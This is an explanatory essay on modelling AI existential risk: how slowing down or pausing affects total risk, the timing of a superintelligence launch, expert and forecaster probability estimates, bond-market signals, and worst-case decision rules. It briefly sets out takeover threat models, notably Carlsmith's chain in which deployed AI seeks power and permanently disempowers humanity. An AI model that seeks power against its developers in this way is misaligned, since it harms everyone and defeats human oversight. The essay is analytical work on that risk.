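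Houlden's original results for the case where the planner chooses the length of the pause contained a coding error that made the program stop at a local optimum. A correction in August 2025 reported worthwhile pauses that the faulty code had missed. All these results assume that the hazard falls while deployment is paused, and Houlden warns that this happens only if people invest in safety during the pause.

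## Does slowing down lower the total risk, and is there a best time to launch?

Slowing AI development can lower or raise the total risk, depending largely on the mix of state risk, which builds up with time, and transition risk, which comes only from moving to a new level. An AI model already in use could act against its developers' intentions on any day, so Gan counts this state risk by the month. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, carries a transition risk.

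If developers spread one year's progress over two years, state risk doubles because the world spends twice as long at each level of capability, while transition risk stays the same. A complete pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but existing models remain dangerous. On this accounting, slower development helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. This equals a cumulative hazard of 1.39, half of which is state risk, which grows with time. If development took twice as long and nobody learned more about safety, the state risk would double, raising the total hazard to 2.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5 percent. Extra safety knowledge would have to cut this higher hazard by a third to offset the delay.

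### Passing through danger faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the same problem for technology as a whole, including nuclear weapons and biotechnology. In their simplest model, all risk is state risk. The hazard rate $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$, which keeps rising. The cumulative risk is

$$X=\int \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

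where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. Humanity survives in the long run with probability $e^{-X}$. The second integral adds up the risk level by level: doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and therefore halves the risk there.

If $X$, the total hazard added up over time, is finite, a speed-up lowers it, even if bringing a risky technology forward makes the next few years more dangerous. If $X$ is infinite, catastrophe is certain, so a temporary speed-up can't make it more likely. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

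This argument assumes that everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule. The hazard is $(1+t)^k/(1+t)^2$, where the numerator represents dangerous technology and the denominator represents protection. If the technology does not advance ($k=0$), humanity has a 37 percent chance of long-run survival. With $k=0.5$ the chance is 14 percent, and with $k=1$ or more it is zero. An AI race may be closer to this case than to one in which everything speeds up together, since companies can accelerate capabilities without laws and safety research speeding up to match.

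### Why a richer society might become safer

So far, nothing in the model explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. If people consume a share $x$ of what technology allows, consumption is $C=Ax$ and the hazard is

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}=\bar\delta A^{\alpha-\beta}C^{\beta}.$$

With $x$ fixed, better technology raises the hazard ($\alpha>0$). But if $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, a society that holds its consumption constant and puts all further gains into safety can lower the hazard.

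While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard grows $\alpha$ times as fast as technology. As in Jones's models, the value of life relative to consumption rises as people get richer, and at some point the planner starts to cut $x$. If the curvature $\gamma$ of utility is above 1, the hazard eventually declines at the rate

$$\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}\,g,$$

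where $g$ is the growth rate of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution first worsens and then improves as countries develop.

Their numerical path starts in 1949 and uses 2 percent for both $g$ and the discount rate, with $\gamma=1.5$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$. The hazard reaches 0.1 percent a year in 2024, peaks at just under 0.2 percent around 2049, and in the long run decays exponentially at 0.4 percent a year. On this path, humanity in 2024 has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

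That decline is slow and expensive. More than nine-tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak. Consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 percent a year because the rest of the growth goes to safety. A century after the peak, safety spending takes up at least 70 percent of potential consumption, far more than Jones's 15.8 percent of GDP.

Speeding up helps less than the general argument might suggest. In the same simulation, a ten-year leap in all technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off danger of a little over 1 percent from the leap itself would cancel that benefit.

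The result also depends heavily on the curvature, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough and catastrophe is certain in the long run. Lashkari's evidence on how the value of life rises with income suggested a $\gamma$ of about 0.3 to 0.8. At 0.8, with the other numbers unchanged, the hazard settles at 0.2 percent a year, so civilisation would last about 500 more years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prefer values above 1, as most macroeconomists do.

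### When speed itself is dangerous

To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on speed as well:

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}\dot A^{\zeta}x^{\beta}.$$

Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by $2^{\zeta}$ but halves the number of years needed to reach a given level of technology. If the planner doesn't respond, the total risk along the way is multiplied by $2^{\zeta-1}$. When $\zeta=1$, speed doesn't affect the total risk, because each new technology carries a fixed danger whenever it arrives. When $\zeta=2$, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

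A planner who does respond will tighten safety policy when progress speeds up. Once the planner has started to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

$$\zeta<1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma-1},$$

which is 5 with the numbers above, compared with 1 when there is no response. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their formula exaggerates this effect. It treats one safety measure as protection against any number of simultaneous experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens works like that, but safety equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

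Moving fast and standing still are both dangerous, which implies a safest speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that this speed is typically positive "and may easily be high". Below it, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. According to a passage of the revised paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest speed is finite if the transition hazard (the danger of moving fast) is convex in speed, meaning that each further increase in speed adds more danger than the last. It remains above zero as long as there is any state risk (the danger of standing still).

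A small example shows how this works. Let the state hazard be $h$ a year and the transition hazard $kv^2$ a year, where $v$ is speed and today's speed is 1. Covering a given stretch of progress takes time proportional to $1/v$, so the total risk is proportional to

$$\frac{h}{v}+kv.$$

Total risk is lowest at $v=\sqrt{h/k}$, where the two yearly hazards are equal. If $h$ is 0.1 percent, the safest speed is half of today's when $k$ is 0.4 percent and twice today's when $k$ is 0.025 percent.

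The safest speed of progress can be positive and still be well below the current one, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper doesn't show that caution belongs in steering, "not in braking", as the business newsletter 2PM concludes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model. They recommend favouring targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress.

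### Is this a "time of perils"?

Many people who work on existential risk believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short period of high risk that will end in lasting safety if civilisation survives it. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that they have mostly asserted this without a strong defence.

A great deal depends on it. Suppose instead that every century carries the same risk $r$ of extinction, and that each century survived is worth $v$. Getting through the present century is then worth $v/r$ in total, counting all the centuries that may follow. Removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by $fr$, so it is worth

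$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

If the risk is the same in every century, removing all of this century's risk adds only the value of one century, however high that risk is, because the same danger returns in the next. A high risk makes safety work enormously valuable only if the risk is going to fall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer the Kuznets curve as a reason to expect that fall in risk. Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the current version withstands his criticism. Their explanation does supply a mechanism where there was only an assertion, but it works only if curvature is above 1, safety spending can outpace new dangers, and a planner responds sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments currently respond far from optimally.

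History provides evidence of danger today, but little evidence about whether that danger will pass. Researchers have estimated from humanity's long survival that the risk of extinction from natural catastrophes is below one in 870,000 a year. If the extinction risk is now 0.1 percent a year, it has risen at least 870-fold.

### The simplest timing rule

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) gave a simple answer to the narrower question of when to launch a single dangerous system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks.

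Suppose a launch today would cause a catastrophe with probability $p_0$, and safety work lowers that probability at a continuous rate $s$, so that it is $p(t)=p_0e^{-st}$ after $t$ years. Meanwhile, people die of other causes at rate $m$, and a successful launch would end those deaths. The chance that a person lives until the launch and then survives it is

$$e^{-mt}\left(1-p_0e^{-st}\right).$$

Waiting a little longer adds $sp$ to the chance of a good launch and loses $m(1-p)$ through deaths in the meantime. At the best moment these are equal, which gives

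$$p=\frac{m}{m+s},\qquad t=\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{p_0(m+s)}{m}.$$

If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls at a rate of 20 percent a year through safety progress, and the death rate is 2.5 percent a year (an average of 40 more years of life), the best time to launch is after about 2.9 years, when the risk has fallen to 11 percent. A person then has an 82.6 percent chance of reaching the new era, compared with 80 percent for an immediate launch and 76 percent for a launch after ten years.

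Under the rule, the best launch date is much later if $m$ is the yearly chance that humanity dies out from other causes. If that chance is 0.1 percent, the launch should wait until the risk from launching has fallen to 0.5 percent, which takes about 18.5 years. Individual mortality is 25 times as high, so a person who cares only about staying alive has much more reason to hurry.

Selfish governments might hurry too. One that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch AI at a risk of up to 4.8 percent. Safety techniques that cut the risk from 6 to 4 percent could then backfire, because this government would launch when humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

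### Risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure disease and ageing. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

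The simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of around 0.07 percent a year. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate for good, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability $x$ that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy if

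$$(1-x)\times1400>40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below 97 percent. If the launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom then lets safety improve over time. The resulting formula is nearly the same as the simple rule, except that people still die at a low rate after a successful launch. It gives these waits in years:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
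|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The optimal wait tends to be short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, but it can also be short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting then reduces the risk so little. An immediate launch at 50 percent risk is therefore optimal because people expect to die of something else before the system becomes much safer, not because they are confident in the system.

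Discounting and a better quality of life pull in opposite directions. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the waits change as follows:

| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 | 15.3 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

At a discount rate of 3 percent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 discounted years, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. Discounting makes the gain from a longer life much smaller, so there is less reason to risk the years that people already have. But if life after the launch is much better, discounting also gives a reason to launch sooner, because delayed benefits count for less.

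This second effect has a limit. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, a planner with the same discount rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year would wait whenever the risk was above 34 percent, because waiting improves the chance of reaching that life. Bostrom also allows for people who value extra years less as their lives get longer. When he sets this decline in value at a level typical of health economics, the waits become somewhat longer.

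In the column for 1 percent progress, one reasonable-looking change raises the answer from zero to 29 years, and a second returns it to zero. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

### A short pause near the end

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have an AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months after that, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns.

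The simple rule shows why this favours a short pause. With a death rate of 2.5 percent, if safety improves by 200 percent a year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to 1.2 percent. If progress slows to 5 percent a year, any risk below 33 percent justifies a launch. The pause therefore tends to end when rapid progress ends. In Bostrom's scenarios, it often lasts for months or a few years.

If the planner can also choose how quickly AGI arrives, the best plan in many scenarios is to reach AGI quickly and then wait before launching it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on the burst of safety progress happening and on someone being able to pause once the system exists. A developer with rivals close behind may be unable to pause.

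Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than fixing the date in advance. In another version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows at first how risky the system is, and the chance of failing each test equals the current risk. The planner launches early after repeated passes and waits after failures. These hypothetical tests can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, but they help to identify very dangerous systems. They are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

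Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively afterwards. Enforcement could require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

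These dangers depend on the form of the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but it is brief because the leaders are only a few months apart. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but with more risk of militarisation or of the pause becoming permanent.

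### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's accelerationist position abhorrent. He objects to its focus on people alive today, which leaves out the future generations at the centre of much of Bostrom's earlier work. He also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer suggests a bold conclusion (here, that the world should hurry) but retreats when challenged to a modest one (that hurrying follows from a particular moral view).

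Bostrom has replied that he treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible overall view, and thinks it worth working out what each part implies. His earlier papers worked out the implications of the impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future. One of them, from 2003, showed that very long delays can be best on that view if they lower existential risk. He adds that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future.

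That defence is fair, but even a modest concern for the future changes the answer. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a fifth of its value each year, a purely self-interested person would wait 3.2 years and launch at a risk of about 10 percent. Someone willing to give up a tenth of the resulting life expectancy for the sake of later generations could wait about 11 years and launch at a risk of 1.7 percent.

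Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures well-being and neglects what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Many want humanity to continue, or want their children to live in a world they recognise. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because the old may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. His answer covers relatives who are alive now, but not the wish for humanity to continue.

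Other critics question the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. Raising it to a million years would shorten the wait only from 3.2 years to 3.1, while lowering it to 60 years would lengthen the wait to 8 years. Bostrom agrees that medical progress without superintelligence would also justify waiting longer. He gives the example of a treatment, five years away, that reduces age-related decline by 90 percent. Waiting 50 years would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years without the treatment. He examines such cases separately, without estimating how likely they are.

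In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of people who die. Because the 97 percent rule adds up years of life, it would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 96 of every 100 people, provided the other four lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that trade, so the rule can't be a complete guide even to the interests of those alive now. The rule also treats death as the worst possible outcome, although an AI takeover could leave people alive in terrible conditions.

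Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own, and that people's interests conflict. Old, sick or poor people generally gain from an earlier launch, and young, comfortable people from a later one. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 20 percent a year, the best choice under the simple rule is to launch at once for a person with eight years left to live, and to wait almost five years for a person with 60 years left.

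## Where do the probabilities come from, and what if they cannot be trusted?

Modellers take the starting probability from surveys, forecasting panels, chains of argument or somebody's considered guess, and their results can depend heavily on it. Bostrom's best launch date moves by years when the initial risk changes from 5 to 20 percent, and the best budget in Jones's spending model can drop from a large sum to nothing when the risk falls from 5 to 1 percent.

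### What AI researchers answer

The most quoted numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the team preregistered its analysis and kept most questions the same as in earlier rounds.

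Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction. One version asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. Another asked for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 percent. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because every catastrophe from loss of control is also a catastrophe from AI. Naming the mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

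AI Impacts ran a newer round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median for the general question had risen to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more. Wording mattered even more for dates. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the full automation of every occupation at 2098.

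The sample has obvious gaps. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses, and it probably under-represented researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at these conferences. Some of them are more worried than the median respondent. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)

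Critics suspect a bias towards alarm. Lashkari quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Lashkari also listed ordinary psychological biases, including probability compression, the tendency to pull very small and very large probabilities towards the middle, so that a person who says 5 percent may believe the probability is closer to 1 percent.

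The survey answers may also be too low to use in Jones's model, even if the respondents are right. The model requires an estimate of the risk that would remain if society spent nothing on safety. But as a reader of Hanania's article pointed out, some optimists surely expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI, so their low estimates already include the effect of those precautions.

### Forecasters with track records

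The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for 169 people. About half were experts, many of them on particular existential risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range political and economic questions. They forecast alone, then debated in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. With seven answers of exactly zero excluded, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

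The institute now runs a standing panel of experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

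Combining those two figures requires the probability of rapid progress, but in 2025 the panel instead asked experts what share of panelists would later say that reality most resembled the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, as the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records.

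| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |

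Headlines about "catastrophe" can refer to something much milder. In an MIT study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the threshold for catastrophic harm as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The institute's median expert gave its much deadlier event a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 under slow progress and 1 percent under rapid progress.

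### Multiplying the steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, built an estimate from an argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith gave a probability to each step in a route to catastrophe by 2070, on condition that the earlier steps had happened:

- people can build AI that plans and acts strategically (65 percent);
- they have strong incentives to do so (80 percent);
- aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones (40 percent);
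- some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways (65 percent);
- this leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power (40 percent);
- the result is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent. The method shows readers exactly where they disagree, but small differences compound. Someone who adds ten percentage points to each of the first five steps and leaves the last unchanged gets about 12 percent.

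Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* treats each step's probability as itself uncertain and arrives at a best estimate of 1.6 percent. The result depends on the kind of average used. Suppose a planner thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 40 percent. The geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, is 2 percent, while the ordinary average is about 20 percent. Bates used geometric means but accepted, in the discussion of the paper, that there was a reasonable argument for ordinary averages. The ordinary average is the right one for an expected-utility calculation, since the planner faces a 50 percent chance of a 40 percent risk. The geometric mean is more defensible for pooling different people's opinions.

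The 75 percent chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is less grounded in data. It comes from the judgment of the AI Futures Project, whose quantitative model predicts dates. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that model used measurements of AI coding ability to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Even the dates are very uncertain. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and the same chance of arriving after 2195. No comparable measurement supports the step from such a system to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

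### Can the bond market tell?

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be more reliable than survey answers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, looked for those expectations in real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. The standard relation is the Ramsey equation, here with a term added for extinction:

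$$r=\rho+\delta+\gamma g.$$

The real interest rate $r$ depends on impatience $\rho$, the yearly hazard of extinction $\delta$, the curvature of utility $\gamma$ and the growth rate of consumption $g$. Lending means giving up consumption now for more later, which is less attractive if people expect to be much richer, because extra dollars will be worth little to them, or if everyone may be dead, because the dollars may be worth nothing. Either expectation makes people want to save less and borrow more, which pushes the rate up.

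With $\rho$ at 1 percent, $\gamma$ at 1 and growth of 1.5 percent, the real interest rate is 2.5 percent. It would be 31 percent if people expected growth of 30 percent, or 12.5 percent if they instead expected an extinction hazard of 10 percent a year. Chow and his co-authors also compared countries and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

Yet real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

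The argument is strong against near-certainty but weak against moderate probabilities. Suppose that with probability $P$ an AI boom or extinction comes within $T$ years, and otherwise life goes on as usual. A bond keeps its full value in the ordinary futures, so its price can't fall by more than the fraction $P$, and its yearly return can't rise by more than

$$\frac{-\ln(1-P)}{T}.$$

A 50 percent chance of extinction over 30 years adds at most 2.3 percentage points to the interest rate, and a 10 percent chance adds at most 0.35. Ordinary news about inflation or government debt could completely hide the smaller effect. It is therefore impossible to tell from the bond market whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent.

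Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), looked instead for sudden movements in US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. According to the equation, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. But there were only a few releases, and investors may have expected even more from them.

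Other objections concern the equation. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing", since it can mean more of the goods people already buy or new kinds of goods. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040 has a reason to save for it, and that saving pushes rates down. Fear of extinction may not make people spend heavily either, since they might plan for the futures in which they survive and have to repay their debts.

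*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, because each household's share of the AI workforce will depend on its wealth at that time. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, which makes low actual rates harder to explain. Low rates then mean that investors either don't expect such an arrival soon or don't think about it in this way.

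### How past forecasts have fared

Investors and experts can be wrong together. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

The worst misses were in mathematics. Researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI published a computer-checked, AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters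 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Forecasters' record is less one-sided than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by then.

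This evidence suggests giving more weight to the panel's rapid scenario, in which the median expert's estimate of the risk is five times as high, but it doesn't test any forecast of catastrophe. Superforecasters who misjudged the benchmarks may still be right that people will respond to rapid progress in time.

AI systems might soon supply better forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. About a year earlier, though, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the odds of a market crash. Models of AI risk depend on answers to conditional questions, such as how much a pause or a research budget would lower the danger.

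### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on such estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, they argue that a credible probability needs some basis. Insurers can use records of past accidents, and astronomers can use the laws of motion to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. For extinction caused by AI, they say, there are no comparable past cases and no established theory, so estimates rest on personal judgment, and forecasters cannot build up a track record on events this rare.

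Even 100 questions about rare events may not show which of two forecasters is right when their probabilities differ tenfold. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 1 percent, and the other gives each 0.1 percent. If the first is right, there is still a 37 percent chance that none of the events happens. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that a trend in deaths from current AI would reveal little about existential risk, because people are worried about technology that doesn't exist yet.

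In a reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus defended numerical probabilities because they make people accountable. An official who says that a disaster is "a real possibility" can never be proved wrong. Anyone can check whether a person's 10 percent forecasts of near-term events come true about a tenth of the time, but forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way.

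The stronger reply is that a choice made without numbers still implies some. Suppose that carrying on without a new AI system is worth 100 units of utility, a successful launch is worth 130, and a catastrophe is worth 0. By expected utility, the launch is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)\times130>100,$$

which holds for any $p$ below 23 percent. A government that accepts these values and permits the launch is acting as if the risk is lower than that, whether or not an official ever writes down a probability. Aryeh Englander, a researcher on AI risk, commented on AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the danger, then nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

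Comparing an estimate with a threshold doesn't make the estimate more reliable, but it does reduce how precise the estimate must be, since the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the risk is on. A comment on a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommends finding the thresholds first for this reason. If every credible estimate is well below the 23 percent threshold, the dispute between 1 and 5 percent doesn't matter for this launch. Disagreement becomes a problem when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

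### Planning for the worst probability

Economists use **ambiguity** for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers add tools which express uncertainty without a single probability. One approach keeps a whole set of them. Lashkari wrote the corresponding rule for Jones's problem as

$$\max_a\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\bigl[\pi(a)\,u_C(a)+(1-\pi(a))\,u_N(a)\bigr].$$

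$\Pi$ is the set of probabilities that the planner takes seriously. For each action, the planner finds the probability in the set that gives the lowest expected utility, then picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. This differs from assuming that the worst outcome will happen, which would rule out crossing the road because a car could hit you.

For the launch, the set of probabilities could run from 1 to 25 percent, the lower and upper quartiles in the 2024 survey, and an expected-utility planner could use the survey's mean of 18.3 percent.

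| Probability of catastrophe | Value of launching | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 128.7 | 100 |
| 18.3% | 106.2 | 100 |
| 25% | 97.5 | 100 |

The two planners agree about the evidence and the value of every outcome, but they choose differently. The expected-utility planner launches because 106.2 is more than 100, while the worst-case planner holds back because 97.5 is less than 100.

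The worst-case rule matches a common intuition that people shouldn't risk the world on an unreliable average. Its weakness is that the decision depends on the choice of $\Pi$. A quarter of the respondents gave more than 25 percent, but if the planner had limited the set to 20 percent, the lowest value of launching would have been 104 and both planners would have launched. One extreme probability can therefore determine the decision, however little anyone believes it. A compromise rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Under that rule, the planner here would decline to launch only if the worst case received more than 92 percent of the weight.

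A worst-case rule doesn't always favour caution. Suppose holding back also carries a danger, such as a less careful rival launching first, and the probability of catastrophe from it is between 0 and 30 percent. The worst case for holding back is then 70, and the worst-case planner launches. Regulators who use a worst-case rule to set speed limits on AI development must also choose which dangers to include.

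### Waiting for better information

Both planners in the example have to decide immediately, so the comparison leaves out Lashkari's point that waiting for evidence has value. To estimate that value, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the system is fairly safe, with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance that it is dangerous, with a 50 percent risk. The average risk is 18.5 percent, so launching at once is worth about 106.

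Now add a test that reveals which kind of system it is. The planner launches the safer kind, worth 123.5, and holds back the dangerous kind, worth 100. Before the test, the plan is worth

$$0.7\times123.5+0.3\times100=116.45.$$

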